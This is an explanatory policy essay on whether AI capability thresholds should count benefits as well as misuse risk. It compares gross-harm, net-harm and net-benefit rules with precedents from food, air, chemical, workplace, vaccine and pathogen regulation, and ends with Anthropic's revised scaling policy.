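# Whether AI capability limits should count benefits as well as misuse risk

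## Capability limits derived from acceptable risk, and three ways to treat benefits

A capability limit is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence model beyond which the developer must add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or stop. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, call it a capability threshold. Some limits concern helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and others concern autonomous attacks on computer networks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that set such thresholds.

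A capability that helps attackers usually helps other people too. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to criminals and to the engineers who fix those flaws. Skill in biology can speed the development of a weapon or a vaccine. Both skills also raise economic output. The dispute is over whether these benefits should count in setting the limit and, if so, which ones and at what point in the calculation.

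### Working backward from harm

A capability limit should be based on a view about how much harm is too much. A risk threshold states that view, in words or numbers, as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a society, a regulator or a company accepts. Older industries have had such thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

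Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving the capability limit from a threshold of this sort in three steps. The first is to state the threshold, which means choosing a number and deciding which harms count, over what period, in what territory and by what causal route. A twelve-month period fits the business cycle but would miss a weapons project that takes several years. A rule that covers only direct effects would include the victims of a malicious user but leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

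Analysts next build a risk model, which maps the paths by which a capability could lead to harm. They use it to find the capability limit, which is the level of capability at which the modelled risk would pass the threshold if nobody added safeguards.

Evaluators can test what a model can do with fair confidence, but estimates of the resulting risk remain poor because there have been few past incidents and much depends on expert judgment. The three authors therefore want the risk threshold to inform the capability limit but not to determine it alone.

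The core of a risk model is a product. For each path of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempts (N), times the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such sums:

added harm = sum of N × P × h with AI − sum of N × P × h without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the number of attempts into how many actors there are and how often they attack. The modellers first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how much each factor should change for a given benchmark score. This mapping makes it possible to work backward from a harm figure to a benchmark score.

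P is often a product too, because an attack has stages and all of them must succeed. To use made-up numbers, if the planning stage of a biological attack succeeds 20% of the time, and acquisition, formulation and delivery each succeed 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in 40,000 attempts. If a model raises the success rate of planning to 80%, the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. That is four times as often but still rare, because the physical stages are no easier. Where attackers can choose between routes at some stage, their chances are better than they would be with any single route.

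*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far at the whole derivation. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measured capability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model completed it before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to any paying customer, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

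For comparison, they used a yearly damage total of $1 billion. That figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, though the statute applies it to a single incident. To bring the yearly total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

These dollar figures are not very reliable as forecasts, because Anterola and colleagues chose the pathway values themselves and call them priors for illustration. They place their proposed limit at the point where the rate of complete attacks first becomes reliably non-zero, and say it would stay there even if the dollar figures changed. The harm model therefore helps explain the limit more than it determines it. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

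Companies have mostly skipped the first step, as their safety frameworks typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that a capability limit set this way captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside conditions, such as who the attackers are. Two years earlier, Koessler and colleagues noted the same neglect and pointed out that it can make limits too strict, because attackers may lack access or society may strengthen its defences.

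Experts mildly support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2. This idea scored 0.54. Respondents from private companies were about neutral (−0.08), and the others were in favour (0.70).

### Three rules

The discussion so far has covered only harm, but gains can also be counted, in more than one way. For a given capability level, let G be the gross harm, which is the harm that misuse of the capability adds each year, with nothing subtracted. Let D be the harm of the same kind that the capability prevents, such as attacks blocked or deaths averted. Let B be all other gains, in money. Let T be the risk threshold, and let v be the value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators place on preventing one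 expected death. G, D and T are counted in deaths.

| Rule | A capability level passes if |
|---|---|
| Gross harm | G ≤ T |
| Net harm | G − D ≤ T |
| Net benefit | B − v × (G − D) ≥ 0 |

The capability limit is then the highest level that passes. The net-harm and net-benefit rules both subtract benefits from harms before the comparison, which is called netting. Under the net-harm rule, only lives saved can offset lives lost, so nobody needs to put a price on a life. The net-benefit rule puts all harms and benefits on one scale and has no threshold T, so it can accept any number of deaths if the gains are large enough. Some statutes on other hazards already prescribe one of these rules.

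An invented example shows how much the results of the three approaches can differ. Suppose that models come at three levels of capability, A, B and C, that the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year, and that a death is valued at $13 million. All the other figures are invented, and each is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it.

| Level | Misuse deaths added | Deaths averted | Net deaths | Other gains | Net benefit |
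|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | $2 billion | $1.61 billion |
| B | 160 | 90 | 70 | $8 billion | $7.09 billion |
| C | 700 | 250 | 450 | $20 billion | $14.15 billion |

The gross rule allows only A, because B's 160 deaths and C's 700 both exceed the threshold of 100. The net-harm rule also allows B, whose 70 net deaths are under the threshold. The net-benefit rule allows C, because 450 deaths at $13 million each come to $5.85 billion, well below $20 billion. "Allows" here means the model may be released without extra safeguards. A developer could also release C only to vetted users, which would change the figures.

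Some of these results are more sensitive to errors in the estimates than others. The gross rule depends on one uncertain quantity per level. B passes the net-harm rule only if the model averts at least 60 deaths, so it fails if the estimate of 90 is more than 50% too high. C passes the net-benefit rule even if it averts no deaths, since 700 deaths would cost $9.1 billion. It also passes at any value of a life up to $44 million, but the economic gains must exceed $5.85 billion. All the death figures are averages. Seven hundred expected deaths a year could mean 700 every year or seven million once in ten thousand years, and none of the three rules distinguishes between these without a separate catastrophe cap.

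The gross rule also has the convenience of setting a single capability limit, which netting can remove. If misuse harm only grows with capability, every level beyond the point where it crosses the threshold is over the limit. Net harm, however, can rise and then fall. A model beyond C that added 900 deaths and averted 850 would have a net harm of 50 and would pass, although C fails. A regulator who adopted the net-harm rule would then need to define a forbidden range of capability, or explain why developers may not skip over C.

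The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues is a gross figure because they set the defensive value of AI to zero, which they list as a limitation. Common crime, such as phishing and mass-market malware, accounts for $49.65 billion of their $67.9 billion total, or about 73%. They judge, without a measurement to cite, that defenders' AI is most mature against this kind of crime. They therefore tested how the total would change if defence cancelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the harm from common crime, and found it would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. If defence cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain from skilled attackers, far above the $1 billion reference. With these inputs, the gross and net-harm rules lead to the same verdict on public release. The verdict could change if AI also reduced the harm from intrusions by skilled groups, which they did not model.

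### Marginal risk is a choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount. People sometimes mistake marginal risk for a form of netting because both involve subtraction, but marginal risk subtracts harm that would have happened anyway, not benefits.

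In the invented example for level B, 1,000 people a year die of the relevant attacks in a world without the model. Attackers who have the model kill 160 more and defenders who have it save 90, so the absolute figure is 1,070 deaths a year. The marginal figure is 160 if one counts only what attackers gain, or 70 if one also nets out the lives defenders save.

In practice people mix up the two, because comparing total deaths in the two worlds gives 70, which implicitly subtracts benefits from harms. An uplift test measures how much better a person or group does with the model than without it, and it gives a gross figure when the participants play attackers. Anterola and colleagues combine a marginal baseline with a gross count, since they subtract cybercrime that would exist without AI but ignore what AI does for defenders.

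Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, and measuring the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The hard part is choosing the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several in use or under discussion: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

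The choice of baseline matters because a moving baseline leaves out the risk that earlier models added. In the invented example, a model that adds 40 deaths passes the gross rule. If five such models come out in turn, and each developer counts the earlier ones in its baseline, all five pass, though together they add 200 deaths, twice the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, calls this "risk creep". But it also notes that a baseline fixed at, say, 2023 could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies, finds them inconsistent about which sort of baseline they use, and recommends that they state it.

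Comparison with competitors is the most contested version. A company may reason that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, its own safeguards no longer protect anyone. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if risk does not grow with the number of users and two models together are no more dangerous than either alone. They add that a company can rarely verify a rival's safeguards. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the whole concept of marginal risk as a way of justifying unacceptable risk-taking.

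The arithmetic gives the critic some support. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. With only two developers, it is still 96%, so each of the three can say it adds only about three percentage points.

A company can combine any of these baselines with any of the three rules, so none of this settles whether benefits should count. But the choices interact. Williams and colleagues note that a developer who weighs benefits may release a model with lighter safeguards, and that its rivals may then use that model as their baseline.

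### Setting a threshold and applying it

Koessler and colleagues resolve part of the disagreement about benefits by distinguishing between defining a risk threshold and using one. Much guidance on risk, including that of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, excludes benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as advice about using a threshold. They write that when someone defines a threshold, "benefits should always be taken into account", and that greater benefits justify a higher, less strict threshold.

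Speed limits work the same way. A legislature sets the limit at 110 kilometres an hour instead of 30 because travel has value, but a driver caught at 150 cannot use the value of his trip as a defence. So the gross rule need not ignore benefits. T may already account for them, in which case the rule only forbids counting them again in the comparison.

If a regulator has already accepted more risk because of a model's benefits, subtracting those benefits from the harm counts them twice. For example, a regulator who considered only harm might accept 50 deaths a year, but raise the limit to 100 because capable models also help doctors and network defenders. Level B adds 160 deaths and averts 90. If the developer asks to subtract the averted deaths, the net figure is 70, which is below 100, and B passes.

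But if the averted deaths count only in the threshold, the comparison is 160 against 100 and B fails. If they count only in the subtraction, it is 70 against 50 and B still fails. B passes only because the averted deaths are counted twice, which raises the threshold to 100 and lowers the risk figure to 70.

Benefits can legitimately be counted both when setting a threshold and afterwards, provided they are different benefits. For example, a regulator could raise the threshold to account for economic growth and subtract only averted deaths afterwards. This requires a written record of which benefits went into the threshold, and few published thresholds have one. Regulators seldom derive their thresholds from benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, most have copied them from other industries or jurisdictions.

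Koessler and colleagues say that a company might find that one of its capability limits fails to keep risk acceptable, but leave the limit unchanged because the capability brings substantial benefits. The company would then be considering benefits at a third point, between defining the risk threshold and applying the capability limit. If the threshold already reflected those benefits, the company would be counting them twice, and Koessler and colleagues do not warn against this.

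### The case for each rule

The best argument for the gross rule is that the developer, which knows the model best and would be the natural source for any estimate of its benefits, also earns money from its release. Koessler and colleagues value fixed thresholds partly because a company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. A benefit estimate made at the moment of release gives the company a second number to adjust. The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared the worry. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest agreement among all 98 statements, and the statement that companies may play down risks scored 1.44.

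The gross rule also matches how safety engineers already use the word "risk". Ziosi and colleagues note that the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, unlike ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, whose definition includes opportunities. They add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and lives are at stake.

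The argument for the net-harm rule is that a limit on deaths is meant to keep people alive, and the gross rule can lead to more deaths. A model that added 160 deaths a year and averted 200 would leave 40 more people alive every year, yet the gross rule would forbid it just as it would forbid a model that averted none. The net-harm rule needs no price on life and no view about economic growth, only an estimate of defence as careful as the estimate of attack. Anterola and colleagues, who left defence out, call a parallel model of it "necessary work, not an optional extension". The rule also partly answers the complaint about self-serving estimates, because outsiders can in principle check deaths averted and attacks blocked against records, which they cannot easily do with a forecast of output.

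One argument for the net-benefit rule is consistency. A risk threshold above zero makes sense only if the activity has some benefit, so anyone who sets one has already traded lives against other goods. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies now make such trade-offs implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. Making the trade-off explicit lets other people dispute it, provided that the analysis covers harms as broadly as benefits. An analyst who counts the output that AI adds must also count the losses of the workers it displaces. The surveyed specialists gave cost-benefit analysis a modest rating of 0.59 as a basis for risk thresholds, about the same as expert opinion (0.63).

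In the invented example, a government that values a life at $13 million would pay $20 billion to prevent about 1,540 deaths. If it forbade C to avoid 450 deaths, it would be valuing each of those lives at more than three times what it spends to save others.

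## How regulators of other hazards treat benefits

Legislators and regulators have applied all three rules to other hazards, some for more than sixty years. In most cases, there is a record of why they chose a rule and what happened when a hard case arose.

### Rules that keep benefits out

The strictest gross-harm rule in American law is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food law in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose, the size of the risk or the additive's usefulness. The risk threshold T is in effect zero. Scientists in 1958 could not say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, and a flat ban meant the agency did not have to guess.

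The clause binds the FDA even when the agency considers the harm negligible. In the 1980s, the FDA approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics after estimating that one would cause cancer in at most one user in nine million and the other in one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court overturned both approvals in 1987 because Congress had made no exception for trivial risks. In 2025, the FDA revoked its authorisation of the food colouring Red No. 3 because the dye causes cancer in male rats (FDA, 2025). According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Bans Use of Red No. 3 in Food and Ingested Drugs*, the agency also said that the mechanism does not occur in humans and that the evidence does not support claims that the dye endangers people.

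Many more people would have missed saccharin than would miss a dye. In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, which was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after rats given large doses developed bladder tumours. Diabetics and dieters protested, and within the year Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

Congress retreated from the clause again in 1996 by exempting pesticide residues. The new law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerate more cancer risk from a residue if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, the risk may not exceed ten times the normal allowance in any year, or twice the normal allowance over a lifetime.

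Air pollution law also excludes economic benefits, though it does not demand zero risk. The EPA must set national limits on pollutants such as ozone and soot at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. When it tightened both limits in 1997, trucking associations, other companies and three states sued, partly because the EPA had ignored the cost of compliance. That cost corresponds to B because it is the output that society gives up for cleaner air. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the EPA may not consider this cost when setting the limits.

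The challengers argued that strict limits can themselves cause deaths, because a limit that closes whole industries impoverishes workers and consumers, and their health suffers. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted this as true but found that Congress had provided for it elsewhere, by letting states consider cost when they choose how to meet a limit and letting regulators extend some deadlines. He also thought that cost had so much potential to cancel the evidence of direct harm that Congress would have mentioned it if it had wanted it counted when limits are set.

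Justice Breyer agreed with the result for a different reason. He argued that Congress had wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and that the cost of an invention is hard to estimate in advance. In 1970, opponents warned that requiring a 90% cut in car emissions could put the industry out of business, but the catalytic converter brought large reductions and the industry survived.

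A federal appeals court has since upheld the exclusion of cost over the EPA's objection. In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit for fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under a new administration, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down, in part because it had not considered cost when setting it. The court refused in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (June 2026), holding that cost is irrelevant both to the level of a limit and to the earlier decision whether to revise it.

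### A health benefit that counted in law and not in practice

Under the Clean Air Act, some of a pollutant's benefits do count. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1999 the appeals court ordered the EPA to assess ozone's net effect on health. Justice Breyer later argued more generally that a rule likely to do more harm to health than it prevents cannot be requisite to protect health. The EPA must therefore weigh ozone's direct health benefits against its direct harms, without counting health effects that run through the economy.

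EPA answered in *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003). Its detailed models of nine cities suggested that a limit of 0.09 parts per million instead of 0.08 would raise the number of children with worrying exposures from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. The agency had only rough calculations of ozone's benefit in preventing skin cancer. According to the best documented of these, if ozone fell by 10 parts per billion all summer across 30 eastern states, non-melanoma skin cancers would eventually rise by 0.6% to 1%.

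The EPA judged that this figure could be about ten times too high, mainly because the new limit would lower ozone far more on the worst days than on ordinary ones. It also lacked data on ozone well above the ground and on how much time people spend in the shade. The agency left the limit at 0.08.

Some commenters objected that the lung models rested on simplifying assumptions too. The EPA replied that researchers had gathered substantial data on how people breathe polluted air but had done no comparable work on sun exposure. The reply is fair, but it means that a benefit that legally counted had no influence because nobody had studied it as carefully as the harm. A net-harm rule for AI would have the same problem wherever evaluators test what attackers gain more thoroughly than what defenders gain.

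### Separating the finding from the remedy

American chemicals law began with something close to a net-benefit rule. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could restrict a chemical only if its risk was "unreasonable". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, explained that this finding required the agency to balance the danger against costs and other considerations (EDF 2015).

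In 1989 the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban, holding that the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome measures and had to assess the toxicity of substitutes. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes the agency's later attempts to regulate existing chemicals as largely unsuccessful. The balancing test required the agency to prove that a restriction was worth its cost, and the EPA failed to do so even for asbestos.

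In 2016, Congress separated the question of whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable from the question of how to restrict it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency considers the chemical's benefits, the effect on the economy and the availability of substitutes only when choosing among bans, quantity limits, labels and other measures.

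Benefits can therefore affect how and how quickly the regulator acts, but not the finding itself. In 2024 the EPA used the new procedure to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to convert their plants. An AI regulator could likewise decide from harm alone whether a model exceeds the capability limit, then consider benefits when choosing between extra safeguards, restricted access and a halt.

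The arrangement is still disputed. Manufacturers supported the 2016 law, but Manufacturing Dive reports that ten years later chemical trade groups are urging Congress to reform it, chiefly because reviews of new chemicals run past their 90-day deadline. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would delete the words about ignoring costs from a section on testing chemicals. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, expected two cases then pending in the Fifth Circuit to matter greatly for the EPA's powers.

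### Bands and ratios

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, considers benefits in only some ranges of risk. Its framework, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), uses the nuclear regulator's two figures for the public's yearly chance of death, one in 10,000 and one in a million, but sets the upper limit for workers at one in 1,000. Barring exceptional cases, a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below the lower figure, HSE usually requires no further action. Between the two, people tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, and the operator must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable.

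In British safety law, the meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a safety improvement costs £15 million and would prevent five expected deaths, each valued at £1 million, roughly the figure the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used in 2001. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the improvement because it costs three times what it is worth, but the British test may still require the operator to install it. HSE has never set a fixed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though its guidance mentions factors of two to ten, with higher factors for higher risks.

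The benefits of the plant itself, such as its electricity, are the reason for having a middle band, but they never enter this sum. Within the band, only the cost of precautions counts. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the principle vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation. HSE also has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 a year.

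Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people than about individual deaths. Many use the same threshold for one person's risk of death, one in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Most regulators copy a threshold from another industry, so their limits can differ widely depending on which industry they choose.

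The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, tried to derive its threshold from benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, it uses a target ratio of deaths to benefit to society. It took this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used airline revenue to measure benefit. In an invented example, if aviation caused one death for every $2 billion of revenue, a class of ships that earned $6 billion a year could cause three deaths a year.

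This is the clearest published example of a risk threshold calculated from benefits, but its weakness is that it measures benefits by revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that the value of scientific advances may never appear in a company's revenue. Revenue can also overstate benefits. If shipping companies raised their prices, the number of deaths they were permitted would rise although nobody was better off. A free AI model would have no revenue and so no permitted deaths, however useful it was.

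### A vaccine withdrawn in one country and needed in another

Vaccine regulators cannot judge a vaccine by its harms alone, because every effective vaccine injures somebody. They compare the injuries with the disease that the vaccine prevents. The FDA licensed RotaShield in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. By July 1999 health officials had 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. They recommended suspending vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the product that October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

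Rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 American children a year at the time. Universal vaccination would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions a year, given four million births and a risk of one in 10,000. If one in a hundred of those infants had died, the vaccine would have caused four deaths a year. On deaths alone, RotaShield might well have passed a net-harm test even in the United States. But American hospitals could treat rotavirus with fluids, and the vaccine was sending healthy babies to surgery. Officials also had to consider whether parents would lose confidence in other vaccines.

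The balance of benefit and risk was very different in poorer countries. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar et al., 2003) estimated that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year worldwide, and that one child in 293 would die of it by the age of five. That is about 3,400 deaths per million infants, so a vaccine that prevented only half of them would save about 1,700 lives. At the worst rate found by Murphy and colleagues, the vaccine would cause 214 obstructions per million infants. Even if all of these were fatal because no surgeon was available, the vaccine would save about eight lives for each death it caused.

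The ethicist Charles Weijer (2000), in *The future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, argued on such grounds that research on the vaccine should continue in developing countries. The objection was partly that RotaShield had never been through large trials in the poorest countries of Africa and Asia. It was also political, since few health ministers wanted to recommend a product that the United States had judged unsafe for its own children. No poor country adopted the vaccine.

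Two replacements reached the American market in 2006 and 2008, after their makers had tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. Later studies found that these vaccines also cause some bowel obstructions, but at a lower rate, and regulators kept them in use. The earlier decision to withdraw RotaShield was based on the American balance of risks, but it also kept the vaccine from children in countries where the balance was different. Developers who release AI models worldwide face the same problem, because defences against misuse also vary between countries.

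### Research on pandemic viruses

Gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous, comes closest to the AI case because its results could help scientists prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one. In October 2014, after accidents that summer with anthrax and influenza samples in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The National Institutes of Health then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

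Gryphon's report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), assessed the risk of accidents by modelling how a virus could escape from a laboratory and spread. It compared the modified viruses with natural strains and did not estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic, because data on laboratory errors were too poor. It assessed benefits qualitatively, considering whether an experiment could yield knowledge that safer methods could not, and what obstacles could keep that knowledge from improving vaccines or surveillance. It had no common scale that would allow the risks to be subtracted from the benefits.

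Scientists' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million, so no estimate of the benefits could have settled whether they outweighed it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, replied that an escape leading to onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

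The health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no equally effective but safer method existed. A White House policy of May 2024 still required weighing benefits against risks for the most dangerous experiments, extended oversight to many more pathogens, and made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects.

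In May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The order defines such research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. The definition does not consider expected benefits. Policy had gone from a halt to weighing each project's risks and benefits and back to a halt, and no one had produced agreed estimates of either.

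### Whether people accept more risk for more benefit

Netting benefits against risks assumes that people will tolerate a larger risk in return for a larger benefit. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). For activities such as driving, flying and hunting, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what participants spent on the activity or earned by it. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance by trial and error, so existing risks revealed what people would accept.

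Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also found that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose the activity than when it is imposed on them. The maritime ratio is stricter because it allows only twice the deaths for twice the benefit.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested the premise of Starr's method by asking people directly. Members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They also said how much safer each should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be. The ratings showed little relation between existing risks and benefits, and most participants thought current risks were too high. That undermines Starr's method,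 because people may put up with risks they don't find acceptable.

Yet participants called higher levels of risk acceptable when the benefits were greater. The level they accepted also depended on qualities such as whether the risk was voluntary and familiar. The sample was small and unusual, so the study is weak evidence for any particular trade-off between risk and benefit. It does support considering benefits when setting a threshold, and it gives a reason not to infer that threshold from past behaviour.

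### What decided the choice of rule

Regulators have counted benefits most readily when the benefits and harms were of the same kind and fell on the same people. Rotavirus vaccine protects infants from one illness but exposes them to a risk of another, bowel obstruction. Ozone's harmful and protective effects both fall on the health of the people who live under it. Where one group gained money and another became ill, as with air pollution, American legislators excluded the gain when setting the rules for limits. The victims of an AI-assisted attack will often be people who never used the model, and whether they have consented or could be compensated is a separate moral question.

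A second influence was whether benefits could be considered at a later stage. Congress could leave cost out of air limits because states and regulators may consider it later, and the 2016 chemicals law works the same way. The Delaney Clause allowed no such later step, so saccharin needed a new act of Congress to stay on the market. Similarly, an AI developer that crosses a capability limit can often restrict access to the model instead of withdrawing it, and legislators can more easily keep a limit strict when the response to crossing it is adjustable.

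The asbestos case shows that a balancing test favours whichever side does not carry the burden of proof. Before 2016, the EPA carried it. Under the 2017 rules on pandemic viruses, by contrast, reviewers had to be satisfied that an experiment's benefits justified it before it could receive funding. Two regulators could therefore weigh benefits against harms on the same evidence and reach opposite results.

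## Whether AI developers' policies and AI laws count benefits

Legislatures chose the rules for food colourings, air pollution and chemicals, but AI companies mostly choose their own, because the AI laws passed so far tend to require a safety policy and let the company decide its content. A company can count benefits when it sets a capability limit, chooses safeguards for a model that has crossed the limit, or decides whether to release a model. Anthropic has moved furthest towards counting benefits.

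### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying stricter safeguards to a series of capability limits. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This is the gross-harm rule with a threshold in words instead of numbers. Benefits may have influenced what Anthropic considered acceptable, but the promise did not include them when comparing risks with that threshold.

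Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, states the aim that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The policy therefore applies the net-benefit rule but does not require a numerical calculation.

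Anthropic's capability limits are based on harm. One applies to models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, and another to models that help people with basic technical training make a known one. For each limit, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer whose models pass one of the weapons limits make a strong argument that they will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, with no exception for useful models. Anthropic has not committed to follow this recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

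Anthropic does commit to the stricter rule in two situations. If it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their protections.

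Anthropic often publishes its weighing of a model's benefits after releasing the model. Its Risk Reports cover the models that are already public on a given date, and it does not publish one with each new model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not a new judgment on benefits.

### The collective-action argument

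Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on the safeguards of every frontier developer. If one developer paused to build better protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

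Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a limit. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. American policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone could not provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is "currently not possible".

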